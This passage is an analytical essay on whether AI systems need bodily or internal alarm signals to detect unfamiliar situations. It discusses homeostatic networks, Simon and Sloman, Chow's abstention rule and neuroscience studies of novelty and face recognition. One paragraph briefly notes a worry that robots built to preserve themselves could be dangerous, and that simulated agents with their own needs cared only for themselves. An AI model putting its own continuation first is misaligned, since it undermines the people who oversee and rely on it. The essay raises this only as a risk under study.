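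The human side of the comparison isn't about noticing unfamiliarity either. Someone who sees a point-light display for the first time still recognises the walker made of dots. Her usual way of seeing people works, so she doesn't need a signal that the display is unfamiliar.

It is also doubtful that people succeed because they have bodies. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press release about the *Neuron* paper, attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience. But it also says that newborns, who have hardly any such experience (although they did move in the womb), can recognise the figure. *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* describes a network with no body, whose only input is how small patches of a video move from frame to frame. On more than 62,000 test videos, including many variations on point-light displays, it beat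 the other AI models by up to 29% in accuracy. So general-purpose models may do badly because of how they process motion.

### Uncertainty in the press releases

The preprint is mainly about understanding, social behaviour and safety, and its safety argument relies largely on empathy and cooperation. Uncertainty is much more prominent in the publicity for the journal version. In the UCLA release, Kadambi says that your body registers when you are uncertain or depleted, and that AI systems have no equivalent. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says in the same release that without internal costs an AI system "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors".

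McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, an article for the University of Southern California, writes that internal embodiment would help AI systems adapt to unfamiliar contexts instead of behaving unpredictably. They would put off answering or look for more information instead of making a wrong guess. These behaviors would cover all three jobs of an alarm, but they are predictions, and neither the point-light tests nor the proposed benchmarks measure them.

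Both releases also concede that a machine would not need to copy human biology. According to UCLA Health, the internal variables could be persistent signals that track "uncertainty, processing load and confidence", as long as these signals influence what the system does over time. McNulty says that engineers could simulate the regulatory role of bodily states.

If a running record of confidence counts as internal embodiment, this view is much closer to the view that a computed signal is enough, and the proposal depends on how good the signals are. Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap* gives the example of a signal reporting that the system is at 90% of its processing capacity and has low confidence in its answer. (The outlet's staff seem to have added this example.) A record of confidence would not have helped with the eleventh skin condition, because the classifier reported 97% confidence. Processing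 load would not have helped either, because a simple classifier performs the same calculations on every picture, however strange. A system can also reach 90% of its capacity on routine work.

Making the signal persistent could still be useful. Suppose a clinic changes cameras and the classifier's average confidence drops from 91% to 86%. No single picture looks suspicious, but a record of the confidence scores over several hundred pictures would show the drop. Software can keep such a record in a few lines of code.

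This view differs from others in requiring that a machine have built-in disincentives. Kadambi told McNulty that current systems have no built-in costs or disincentives. Developers do penalise wrong answers during training, so she presumably means disincentives that remain while the system is in use, as hunger does for an animal. Damasio helped run an experiment on roughly this idea several years earlier.

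### A network that depends on what it classifies

Man and colleagues compare their design to a person who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and occasionally drink one to stay suitably alert. Mistaking one for the other would leave her too drowsy or too jittery to tell the next cups apart.

The network classifies handwritten digits, and its equivalent of alertness is its learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network keeps giving old answers. If the rate is too high, each new example erases much of what the network learned before. The digits 0 to 4 lower the learning rate and the digits 5 to 9 raise it, but the network can "ingest" or reject each digit.

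The choice comes up at regular intervals, for example every 100 digits. If $\eta$ is the current learning rate, $\delta$ is a fixed step and $\hat{y}$ is the digit the network thinks it sees, the program first works out a candidate rate:

$$\eta' = \begin{cases} \eta + \delta & \text{if } \hat{y} \geq 5 \\ \eta - \delta & \text{if } \hat{y} \leq 4 \end{cases}$$

It then makes a copy of the network, trains the copy at the candidate rate on up to 100 recent images with their correct labels, and measures how many of those images the copy classifies correctly. It does the same at the current rate. If the candidate rate gives higher accuracy, the network ingests the digit and $\eta'$ becomes the new learning rate.

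The rate started at 0.005 in the experiments, and the step in the published outline of the program is a tenth of that. If the network reads a 7, the program compares a rate of 0.0055 with 0.005. If the copy using 0.0055 gets 64 of the 100 recent images right and the copy using 0.005 gets 60, the rate goes up to 0.0055.

To produce concept shift, Man and colleagues picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every 0 was labeled a 9 and every 9 a 0. They varied the number of swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images) and ran each condition 20 times. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random. They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing and got similar results.

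When the labels never changed, the constant rate gave the best accuracy and the homeostatic network did slightly worse. The difference stayed small up to about 10 swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. Results with the wandering rate varied widely between runs.

The homeostatic network's learning rate settled at different levels depending on how often the labels changed. Man and colleagues also alternated calm periods with "stormy" ones, when labels were swapped frequently. The network raised its rate quickly when a storm began and had the best average accuracy across all the periods. But the rate fell very little when the storm ended, so the network did relatively badly in later calm periods. The accuracy test may be partly responsible, since it trains and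 scores each copy on the same recent images, which could favour high rates because they fit recent examples closely.

### Did the vulnerability help?

These results show that a network can cope with rapid label changes by adjusting its learning rate. Man and colleagues attribute this ability to the network's vulnerability, meaning that a misread digit can lead to a bad decision about the learning rate and so to more misread digits. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of this vulnerability.

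The homeostatic network differed from the others in two ways. It was supposed to be vulnerable to the digits, and it tested each change of learning rate for accuracy on recent labelled images before accepting it. A fair comparison would include a network that runs the same test but proposes changes without regard to the digits, for example by choosing at random whether to try a higher or lower rate.

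The published outline of the program suggests that the coin might work just as well. In the outline, the rate changes according to the digit the network outputs, regardless of the true digit. If the network classifies a 7 as a 2, the program tests a lower rate instead of a higher one and adopts it only if accuracy improves. Unlike the person who drinks beer by mistake, the network gets the effect that matches its output. At worst, the program misses a chance to test a better rate. If the full program works the same way, the network was barely vulnerable to its own mistakes, and the accuracy test probably accounts for most of its success.

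The constant learning rate is also a weak comparison. It stayed at 0.005, where all the networks started, while the homeostatic network could adjust its rate to suit the conditions. A higher constant rate might have done much better at 500 swaps per epoch, although it would probably have done worse in calm conditions. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with standard optimisers such as ADAM, which adjust the size of learning steps automatically. They argue that such methods accumulate information that goes out of date when the labels change. This is a reasonable concern, but we can't tell from it how much worse those methods would have done.

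The network also needs the correct labels for recent images, since a pure concept shift does not change the images themselves. But with those labels, counting recent mistakes would also reveal that something had changed. A skin clinic would have to confirm the diagnoses of its latest patients before using either method, and by then it would have treated some of them.

The experiment also didn't include images of an unfamiliar kind. Man and colleagues point out that they reused the same training images over many epochs, so the network never had to learn from new patterns. It would have classified a letter of the alphabet as a digit, much as the skin classifier gave the eleventh condition one of its ten labels. The network responds to unfamiliarity by changing how fast it learns, which is part of the third job of an alarm, but it cannot identify an unfamiliar case.

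No one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with the missing comparisons. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues more broadly that vulnerability and mortality help agents cope when conditions change, but it does not test this. Other work on machines with needs has turned to how they treat one another. For example, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) simulates agents that eat to maintain their energy.

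That research responds to a worry Man and colleagues raise about their own proposal, that robots designed to preserve themselves could be dangerous. As a remedy, their 2019 paper suggests giving machines more feelings so that they can understand the interests of others. Kadambi and colleagues report that in simulations, agents with their own needs helped each other only when the researchers linked the agents' internal states. Without that link, an agent's needs gave it a reason to look after only itself.

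## The view that a computed alarm is enough

Some researchers think a machine with no needs of its own, and so no reason to put itself first, could still cope with unfamiliar situations. It would need an internal signal that tracks unfamiliarity and can change what the machine is doing. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when researchers who wrote programs to model human thought tried to explain what emotions do.

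### Simon's interrupts

The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computer programs pursue a single goal and have no emotions, while human thinking serves many motives and begins in feeling. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, agreed that this was true of most existing programs. He wanted to show that a theory of the mind as an information processor could still account for multiple motives and emotion.

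Simon started from the fact that people have many goals but can attend to only a few things at once. Usually they can schedule them. A hungry person can finish writing a letter and then eat. This works as long as the goals take up a small part of the available time and arise well before they become urgent. Simon thought a system could handle many goals in this way without anything resembling emotion.

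Scheduling goals one after another fails when something urgent comes up. For example, a system that is writing a letter when the house catches fire would finish the letter first. Simon concluded that such a system also needs an interrupt mechanism, a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions during the main task and can stop that task.

Hunger and thirst can work like this too. In Simon's design, each drive grows with the time since the person last ate or drank and interrupts when it crosses its own threshold. The design avoids the "total need" that Solms warns about without using feeling, because it never adds hunger to thirst. But the thresholds don't settle what to do when both drives cross them at once, which is the kind of conflict Solms thinks feeling resolves.

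Simon equates emotion with the interrupt mechanism, writing of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". By this usage, a program that can halt a computer's other work has at least a crude emotion, whether or not it feels anything. Many people would reject that use of the word, but his argument that a busy system needs interrupts doesn't depend on it.

He also thought that a sudden loud noise first interrupts the brain's current goals, then the brain arouses the body, and then the person feels the arousal. As evidence, he cited animals that still behaved emotionally after researchers had destroyed much of the connection between the brain and the nerves that control organs such as the heart. If he was right about the order, the feeling comes too late to cause the interruption. It could still influence what the person does next, so his account doesn't rule out Damasio's somatic markers,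 which are supposed to guide choices.

Simon expected emotion to fade as a situation becomes familiar. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk with few interruptions and little emotion. But the novice presumably breaks off because of a wobble or an approaching car, not because cycling is unfamiliar. Simon says outside events are most likely to interrupt when they are intense and unexpected. A photograph of an eleventh skin condition is not intense, and it contradicts no prediction the classifier made. Simon explains what an alarm must do once something sets it off, but says much less about how a system could notice something strange that doesn't stand out.

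### Sloman's alarms

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman built on Simon's idea. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) described emotions as arising from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. The psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) grouped this theory with Simon's and their own, as theories in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts between goals.

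In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt one another, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible. It doesn't follow that the robot needs the emotional states. Sloman (2004) says in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that many readers misread the title as claiming that robots need emotions.

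Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, describes the design in more detail. It has three layers that run at the same time. As a hiker crosses a rocky slope, for example, the reactive layer adjusts her steps without planning. The deliberative layer works out what would happen if she took each path. The third layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and partly controls her thinking, so she might notice that she has been worrying about which route to take instead of choosing one.

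The alarm is a separate mechanism that takes in signals from throughout the system and can redirect the whole system. For example, if a rock tips under a hiker's foot, she stops planning, shifts her weight and gets a surge of adrenaline. Planning is slow and easy to disrupt, so the design also has a filter that keeps minor events from interrupting it. The filter's threshold can rise during an urgent or intricate task, but a strong enough alarm still gets through.

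An alarm has to act faster than the hiker can reason, so Sloman makes it a simple pattern matcher. He calls it "stupid" and capable of mistakes, though training can improve it. He thinks a stupid mechanism to override the slower layers would be unnecessary if those layers could work faster and with better information.

This is why Sloman regards emotions as a by-product. A useful mechanism, he argues, can have side effects that don't contribute to its usefulness. He compares emotions to "thrashing", which can happen when a computer runs many programs at once and spends more time moving them in and out of memory than running them. Running many programs is very useful, but a good computer doesn't need to thrash, and adding memory improves it by reducing the thrashing. Sloman accepts that some emotions are useful, such as aggression in an animal defending its nest.

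A fast pattern matcher is poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar situations. It may make a hiker jump at a stick that looks like a snake, but it has no pattern for a danger that resembles nothing she or her ancestors encountered. Somatic markers have the same limitation. Meta-management looks more promising, because a system that monitors its own thinking could detect that its predictions keep failing even if it doesn't recognise the cause.

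Sloman was unsure how much of the design would carry over to software without a body, which doesn't face physical dangers like loose rocks. But he pointed out that events can also move fast inside a computer network, such as when administrators are fighting off intruders. He didn't claim that the AI systems of his day had everything they needed, and wrote that they do not really care whether they succeed. He also said the version of his design meant to represent the human mind was too simple to take seriously as a model of one. His work proposes which parts an intelligent system needs, but it doesn't show that a system with those parts would handle unfamiliar situations well.

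### The car horn

Damasio drew the opposite conclusion about emotion from his patients with brain damage. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had frontal lobe damage after an operation for a brain tumour. Afterwards he persisted with unimportant tasks, could not keep a job and lost his money and his marriage. He had also lost some of his emotional reactions.

In *Damasio's Error*, Sloman (2009) summarises the argument as the claim that intelligence requires emotion because frontal lobe damage impairs both. He compares this to a car with a damaged battery. The horn doesn't work and the car won't start, but a car doesn't need a horn to start. Similarly, Elliot's injury may have damaged something that both his emotions and his decisions depended on, such as the control of attention.

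Sloman is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, and he adds that it could still be true. A mechanic could find out whether the car needs its horn to start by cutting the wire to the horn and turning the key. The equivalent test in people would be to see whether someone who has lost the bodily signals but has undamaged frontal lobes still makes good decisions.

His other objections are less convincing. He says that people can learn to choose between conflicting motives while completely calm, and that his own experience makes this obvious. But a somatic marker can influence a choice without the person noticing, so feeling calm is not good evidence that no marker was involved.

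He also argues that the claim that intelligence needs emotion is trivial if "emotion" covers every preference, since nobody can choose between options without preferences. If "emotion" instead means one process disrupting another, he considers the claim false, because disruption often leads to worse decisions. This argument works against people who use the word loosely, but Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is more specific than either version and can only be tested with evidence about people.

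### The functional argument

Simon's and Sloman's work suggests a general argument that machines don't need a body to have a useful alarm:

1. An alarm does its work through what it responds to and what it changes.
2. Engineers can specify both of these without referring to a body.
3. So a system can have a working alarm without a body.

The first premise fits the three jobs of an alarm, since detecting is a way of responding to something, and interrupting and guiding are ways of changing something. The premise is compatible with feelings being useful. A feeling of suffocation may guide someone out of a burning building, but the premise implies that another state with the same causes and effects would guide her just as well. Solms concedes that unfelt states could conceivably do this.

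Someone could object that it also matters how an alarm is built. In *Do somatic markers need to be somatic?*, the computer scientist Colin Johnson (2004) compares bodily reactions to hardware interlocks, safety devices that work independently of a machine's main controls. An interlock on a radiotherapy machine might measure the radiation with its own sensor and shut the machine down if too much comes out in a minute. It keeps working even if the main sensors break or the programmer has made a mistake. Johnson suggests that evolution may have used the body in a similar way, to respond to danger without relying on the brain's more complicated judgements. He also suggests that a bodily reaction can reach many parts of the brain at once.

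The comparison is speculative, but independence is a good requirement for an alarm. The skin classifier's confidence figure isn't independent, because it comes from the same scores as the diagnosis, and whatever distorts one can distort the other. But an independent alarm doesn't have to be in a body. Johnson's example is a device in a hospital machine, and a software team could train a separate detector or add a second sensor. The first premise still holds if what an alarm responds to includes what it would respond to when the main system has failed.

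The objection to the second premise is harder to answer. Engineers can write a rule for each danger they have foreseen, but those rules may not cover an unfamiliar situation.

Defenders of the computed alarm can reply that humans could not have evolved with a list of these situations either. Office fires played no part in human evolution, but people caught in one notice that they are suffocating because their bodies respond to too much carbon dioxide, whatever the cause. The radiation interlock works the same way, since its designer has to know how much radiation is too much but doesn't have to predict every fault that could release it.

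Engineers can also define unfamiliarity by comparison with what a system has learned. Suppose the spots in a classifier's training photographs average 6 mm across, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a program flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average. It will flag a 14 mm spot, which is four standard deviations away. But if a patient with the eleventh condition has a 6 mm spot, the program won't flag it. The engineer doesn't have to list unfamiliar conditions, but still has to choose what to measure, and a new condition may not differ from familiar ones in that measurement.

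The reply shows that an alarm does not need a list, but not that engineers can match what evolution achieved. Natural selection shaped alarms across countless animals over hundreds of millions of years, while a software team may have only a few thousand photographs from one hospital. Evolved alarms also have gaps, such as the human inability to sense carbon monoxide. The functional argument therefore establishes that a useful alarm is possible without a body. The usefulness of a particular alarm depends on how well it separates the cases a system can handle from those it can't.

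### When to hand a case over

Abstention means declining to answer or handing the case to someone else. While studying machines that read characters, the engineer C. K. Chow (1957) worked out a rule for when a machine should abstain. He gave separate weights to errors, rejected characters and correct readings. He published a well-known version of the rule in 1970.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1, handing the patient to a dermatologist costs 0.1, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is right, the average costs are:

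$$\text{answering: } (1-p)\times 1 + p\times 0 = 1-p, \qquad \text{deferring: } 0.1$$

Deferring is cheaper when $1-p$ is greater than 0.1, which means when $p$ is below 0.9. At 95% confidence, answering costs 0.05 on average, so the classifier should answer. At 70% confidence, answering costs 0.3, so it should defer. More generally, if an error costs $e$ and deferring costs $d$, the system should defer whenever

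$$p < 1 - \frac{d}{e}$$

If the penalty were 20 for an error and still 0.1 for deferring, the threshold would rise to 0.995. People choose these penalties, and the rule works the same way whether or not the outcome matters to the system.

Dalitz, in an account of how classifiers can reject cases, gives an equivalent form of Chow's rule, in which a case is rejected when the probability of every class is below $1-t$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold (here 0.1). Because the rule always picks the action with the lower expected loss, no other rule that uses the same probabilities can have a lower average loss.

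But this is true only if the probabilities are correct. Dalitz points out that Chow assumed all classes and probabilities were known in advance, and an unfamiliar situation can violate both assumptions. Suppose the classifier outputs a probability of 0.97 for a group of cases where it is right only 60% of the time. Under the rule, it answers because 0.97 is above 0.9. The average loss from answering would be 0.03 if the probability were correct, but it is actually 0.4, four times the loss from deferring.

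Raising the threshold may not help. Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.97 for each of 1,000 patients. That figure is correct for 900 familiar cases, but the other 100 are unfamiliar, and the classifier is right on only 60% of them. If it answers every case, it makes 27 errors on the familiar cases and 40 on the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 67. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would send all 1,000 patients to the dermatologist, which is as bad as 100 errors when each referral counts as a tenth of an error. If confidence is the only signal, the clinic does better to let the classifier answer every case.

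A second signal that flagged exactly the unfamiliar cases would reduce the total cost to 37. An imperfect signal could still help. If it caught 70 of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flagged 90 familiar ones, the total would be 52.3. If it wrongly flagged 450 familiar ones instead, the total would be 77.5, and the clinic would be better off without it. With these costs, each unfamiliar case caught lowers the total by 0.3 and each false alarm adds 0.07, so the signal is worth having if it produces no more than about four false alarms for each unfamiliar case it catches.

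If all the unfamiliar cases are instead patients with the eleventh condition, the classifier is wrong every time it answers, so each catch saves 0.9 and offsets nearly 13 false alarms. However, the rule determines only whether to hand a case over, not what to do with it afterwards.

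## Whether people need bodily signals to notice the unfamiliar

A few illnesses and injuries take away many of a person's bodily signals but leave the brain largely intact. Studying patients with these conditions comes close to the test suggested by Sloman's car horn example, but most of the studies have tested decisions about money. Noticing that something is new is a different ability, and it starts in the brain.

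### How the brain detects novelty

Research on novelty has concentrated on the hippocampus, a brain structure people need to form new memories. On the usual account, the hippocampus compares sensory input with predictions from memory and becomes more active when the two don't match. *How do memory systems detect and respond to novelty?* (Kafkas and Montaldi, 2018) describes two kinds of novelty. Something has absolute novelty if the person has never encountered it, and contextual novelty if it appears in an unexpected setting. A skin condition has absolute novelty for a dermatologist who has never seen it. A penguin in her waiting room would have contextual novelty, even if she had often seen penguins at the zoo.

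Kafkas and Montaldi doubt that novelty is just a lack of familiarity, which the brain could track with a single signal. Their doubt comes from an earlier experiment in which participants looked at pictures of objects and later saw them again in a brain scanner, mixed with new ones. In one task they rated how familiar each object felt, from 1 to 3, and in another they rated how new it felt. Activity in some brain regions followed only the familiarity ratings, while activity in others, including the front of the hippocampus, followed only the novelty ratings. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes followed the whole range from very familiar to very new, and Kafkas and Montaldi think the brain combines the two signals there.

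Scans like these can't show whether a person needs the regions that are active. Studies of rats provide some causal evidence. Rats with damage to the perirhinal cortex, which lies beside the hippocampus, have trouble telling a new object from a familiar one, but they still explore a pair of new objects. They seem to still respond to novelty even though they can no longer weigh it against familiarity.

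If people have a separate novelty signal, they have something that the skin classifier lacks, since such a signal could be strong even when one diagnosis fits much better than the rest. (A new object in a scanner is not yet an unfamiliar situation in the full sense, though, since nothing goes wrong if the participant treats it like any other picture.)

The brain also begins to sort new from old before sweating or a faster heartbeat could contribute. Kafkas and Montaldi report that people's eyes rest for different lengths of time on new and familiar objects, and that the difference shows within 320 milliseconds, even when people are barely sure which objects are which. Sweating and heart rate change more slowly. Psychologists usually look for a rise in skin conductance, caused by slight sweating, one to four seconds after a picture appears, as Ameller, Picard and colleagues (2017) did in *Implicit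 Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia*. A resting heart beats only about once a second. These bodily changes could still affect how strange the object feels and what the person does about it.

Another brain signal may mark when a person's expectations stop applying. In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that two brain chemicals signal different kinds of uncertainty. Acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty, such as when a bus often runs ten minutes late. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, when events differ so much from expectations that the situation has probably changed. If no bus comes for an hour, the company may have moved the stop. In their model, noradrenaline makes the person rely less on old expectations and learn faster from new events, much as Man and colleagues' network raised its learning rate when the labels began to change. Kafkas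 and Montaldi instead link contextual novelty to noradrenaline and dopamine, and absolute novelty to acetylcholine.

The brain makes the noradrenaline it uses to signal surprise, largely in a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Noradrenaline also circulates in the blood, where it helps raise blood pressure during stress, but little of it passes from the blood into the brain. So a racing heart and a sense of surprise can occur together because the brain causes both.

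### Recognising a face without reacting to it

Research on faces shows that brain damage can remove a person's bodily reaction to familiar faces without removing the ability to tell them from unfamiliar ones. It can also do the reverse. This suggests that people don't rely on the bodily reaction to tell familiar things from unfamiliar ones.

People with acquired prosopagnosia can no longer recognise faces after a brain injury, usually towards the back and underside of the brain. According to *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, they can still identify people by voice or name, and they often learn to pay attention to clothes. In *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), researchers showed familiar and unfamiliar faces to four people who could no longer recognise faces they knew. All four had larger and more frequent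 skin responses to the familiar faces. Other patients have learned to match faces with names faster when the names were correct.

A person's body can react to a familiar face even when she has no idea whose it is. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) describes such knowledge as available but not consciously accessible. The reaction does not help her much, since she still can't greet her husband by name until he speaks. In terms of an alarm's three jobs, her brain has detected something, but the detection does not guide what she says.

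The skin response is also an awkward signal of unfamiliarity because it was stronger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones in these patients, as it is in healthy people. To notice an unfamiliar face from this response, a person would have to register that the usual response was missing.

Some researchers took these results as evidence that the brain has a separate emotional route for recognising faces. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera offer a simpler explanation in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*. A damaged system may keep enough knowledge to pass an indirect test but not enough to produce a name. They built a simple artificial network that recognised faces, then removed part of its visual processing. The damaged network still showed hidden recognition in three tasks. It had no body, so hidden recognition doesn't require one, although the patients' skin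 responses might still have another source.

Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, tested four people with the reverse problem. All four had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Damasio connects with somatic markers. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Tranel and colleagues concluded that the brain processes the facts about a face and its bodily value in separate, parallel systems.

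This is better evidence on whether people need the bodily response than the studies of prosopagnosia, because it shows that people can recognise a face without it. Even one clear case would show this, so the small number of patients is not a serious problem. But Tranel and colleagues report only on sweating, and the patients' hearts or muscles may still have reacted.

### When a familiar face seems wrong

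Capgras delusion seems at first to be evidence that the missing emotional response matters. Someone with this delusion believes that a person close to her, such as her father, has been replaced by an identical-looking impostor. Wilkinson (2015), in *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, sets out the standard explanation from the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young, who suggested that Capgras delusion is prosopagnosia in reverse. On this account, the patient recognises her father's face but does not have the usual emotional reaction to it, so she concludes that he is someone else. Ellis and his colleagues later found the weak skin responses that this explanation predicts, as Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019) recount in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*.

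Ameller and colleagues tested a related idea in 48 people. Sixteen had schizophrenia and a disorder of familiarity, 16 had schizophrenia without one, and 16 were healthy. Each participant saw ten faces of people they met several days a week, ten famous faces and ten faces of strangers, and pressed a key to mark each face as male or female. The healthy participants and the patients without familiarity disorders had stronger skin responses to people they knew than to strangers. The patients with familiarity disorders showed no significant difference. Ameller and colleagues report that the three groups were about equally good at naming the people they knew, but the percentages they give for naming are the same as those for telling men from women, which looks like a copying mistake.

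Of the patients with familiarity disorders, eight found familiar people strange, five took strangers for people they knew, and three did both. If a flat skin response accompanies both errors, something else must determine which one a person makes. Ameller and colleagues did not have enough patients to compare the subgroups.

Tranel and colleagues' patients also lacked the extra skin response to familiar faces, but they identified the people correctly instead of taking them for impostors. Many researchers therefore think that Capgras delusion requires a further fault in how the person evaluates strange experiences. As Wilkinson points out, someone whose mother felt unfamiliar could conclude that they were tired or no longer liked her. Some philosophers instead think that a brain dysfunction causes the belief directly, and that the belief makes the mother feel unfamiliar. A weak skin response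 is compatible with both explanations.

Larger collections of cases only partly fit the standard explanation. Currell and colleagues searched a database of more than 120,000 psychiatric patients in north London and found 34 with strong evidence of Capgras delusion. In 30 of these cases the supposed impostor had replaced a relative or partner, which fits the standard explanation. But seven patients had the belief about other people, such as neighbours or, in one case, the population of Great Britain, and four of the seven did not suspect any relative or partner. Similarly, in an earlier series of 84 cases from south London, 21 patients misidentified people outside the family, and 12 of them misidentified only such people. People don't expect to feel a rush of warmth at the sight of a stranger, so its absence can't easily explain why a stranger would seem like an impostor.

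In the north London series, 13 patients had also given a reason for their belief. Six mentioned a physical difference in the person, and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity. These reasons come from clinicians' notes, and a patient may not know what prompted her belief. Neither series included measurements of skin conductance.

The idea of a missing bodily response has one advantage over that of a fault in face recognition, because it could also explain delusions that don't involve faces. Coltheart and Davies, in *What is Capgras delusion?*, observe that people can have the same sort of belief about a familiar voice, a pet or a personal possession. They add that personally familiar things activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. A person who had lost this reaction might therefore become suspicious of her dog as well as her husband.

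But recognition isn't always intact in people with the delusion. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* describes a man with Lewy body dementia who was poor at picking out famous faces and voices, though not famous names. He was also less confident than healthy people in his judgements about the faces and voices. At least in his case, a missing bodily response can't have been the only impairment.

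### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in the 1990s, and it became the main test of the somatic marker hypothesis. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in game money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks, usually 100 cards in all. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a loss. The player knows that some decks are worse than others but not which ones. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, give the full sequence of cards. The first ten in each deck work out as follows:

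| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players in the original studies gradually moved from the bad decks, A and B, to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025) report in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* that the patients had skin responses after wins and losses, but did not develop the anticipatory response that healthy players had before choosing a card. In healthy players, this anticipatory response was stronger for the bad decks.

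Damasio and his colleagues interpreted the anticipatory response as a somatic marker. They also reported that healthy players began making good choices before they knew which strategy was best, as if their bodies were guiding them. Rolls (2025) recounts the main objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely during the game and found that the players' conscious knowledge of the decks was at least as good as their choices.

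Damasio's group replied the following year that the hypothesis does not require players to be unaware of which decks are bad. Bodily signals could help people use what they know, and some patients with ventromedial damage could say which decks were bad but still chose from them. Latibeaudiere and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis allows for conscious thinking, since it holds that emotion comes first and contributes to conscious knowledge. This defence is fair, but if players know which decks are bad by the time they avoid them, the task doesn't show that bodily signals came before that knowledge.

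The size of the payoffs might also explain the skin response. Decks A and B have larger wins and larger losses than C and D, so a player might sweat more before choosing from them because more money is at stake, whether or not she has learned that they are bad.

The patients' choices may also have a cause largely unrelated to the body. Decks A and B look attractive at first, so a player has to unlearn a good first impression. Rolls thinks the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that overlaps with the ventromedial area, lets people reverse this kind of learning quickly. Patients with damage there may be slow to unlearn, like a classifier that keeps giving an old answer after a concept shift.

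Healthy players are not always good at the task either. Chiu and Lin gave 48 students a version with larger wins and losses but the same net result for each deck. The students preferred B and D, where losses are rare, to A and C, where half the cards lose money. A deck's long-run result had no significant effect on their choices, even when they played the whole game a second time. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that players chose the losing deck B as often as the winning deck D. These players presumably had working bodily signals, yet they did not avoid deck B. One of Maia and McClelland's players still liked deck B at the fortieth card "because the winnings are still pretty high", then went back to it and lost another $1,250.

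Deck B also shows how little the task has to do with unfamiliar situations. Its first eight cards win the player $800. The ninth wins another $100 but costs her $1,250, leaving her $350 down. No somatic marker could have warned her about that card, because all her experience with the deck had been good. She may well have a marker after the ninth card, but by then the danger is no longer unfamiliar.

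### When the signals cannot get through

The studies of faces and cards share a limitation. The brain causes sweating, so when sweating is missing, the region that triggers it may have stopped working, and that region may also affect judgement through connections inside the brain. To find out whether the brain uses the bodily reaction itself, researchers have to study people whose brains work normally but whose bodies can't respond or send signals back to the brain.

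Pure autonomic failure comes closest to removing bodily feedback alone. In this rare disease, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. The patient's brain can no longer produce normal reactions in these organs, so it gets no feedback from them. Rolls reports that when Heims and colleagues gave these patients the Iowa Gambling Task in 2004, they did as well as healthy people. They also did well on tests of identifying facial expressions and understanding social situations.

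If the brain needed a racing heart or a sweating palm to learn which decks to avoid, these patients should have done badly. Rolls acknowledges that Damasio could reply that feedback from the muscles might matter more than feedback from the organs, or that the patients' brains might have simulated the missing reactions. The disease usually begins in middle age or later, so the patients had decades of normal reactions to learn from.

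Appealing to simulation, however, weakens the case for the body. The patients had never played with these decks, so their brains would have had to attach a simulated reaction to something new, which is where the real loop through the body should matter most. Losing game money has no direct effect on the organs, though, so a fairer test might involve something that does, such as spoiled shellfish.

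North and O'Carroll reported in 2001 that people with spinal cord injuries performed about as well as uninjured people on the gambling task. A high injury blocks most sensation from below the neck and much of the brain's control over sweating and blood vessels. But these players still had some bodily feedback, because the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart and gut, bypasses the spinal cord, and the muscles of the face still work.

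Rolls also discusses older studies of emotion after spinal injury. Some patients reported weaker emotions in certain situations, which he thinks could be due to severe disability or aging. But all the patients in the two studies he compares could still feel emotions, and in some cases emotions arising from their own thoughts had become stronger.

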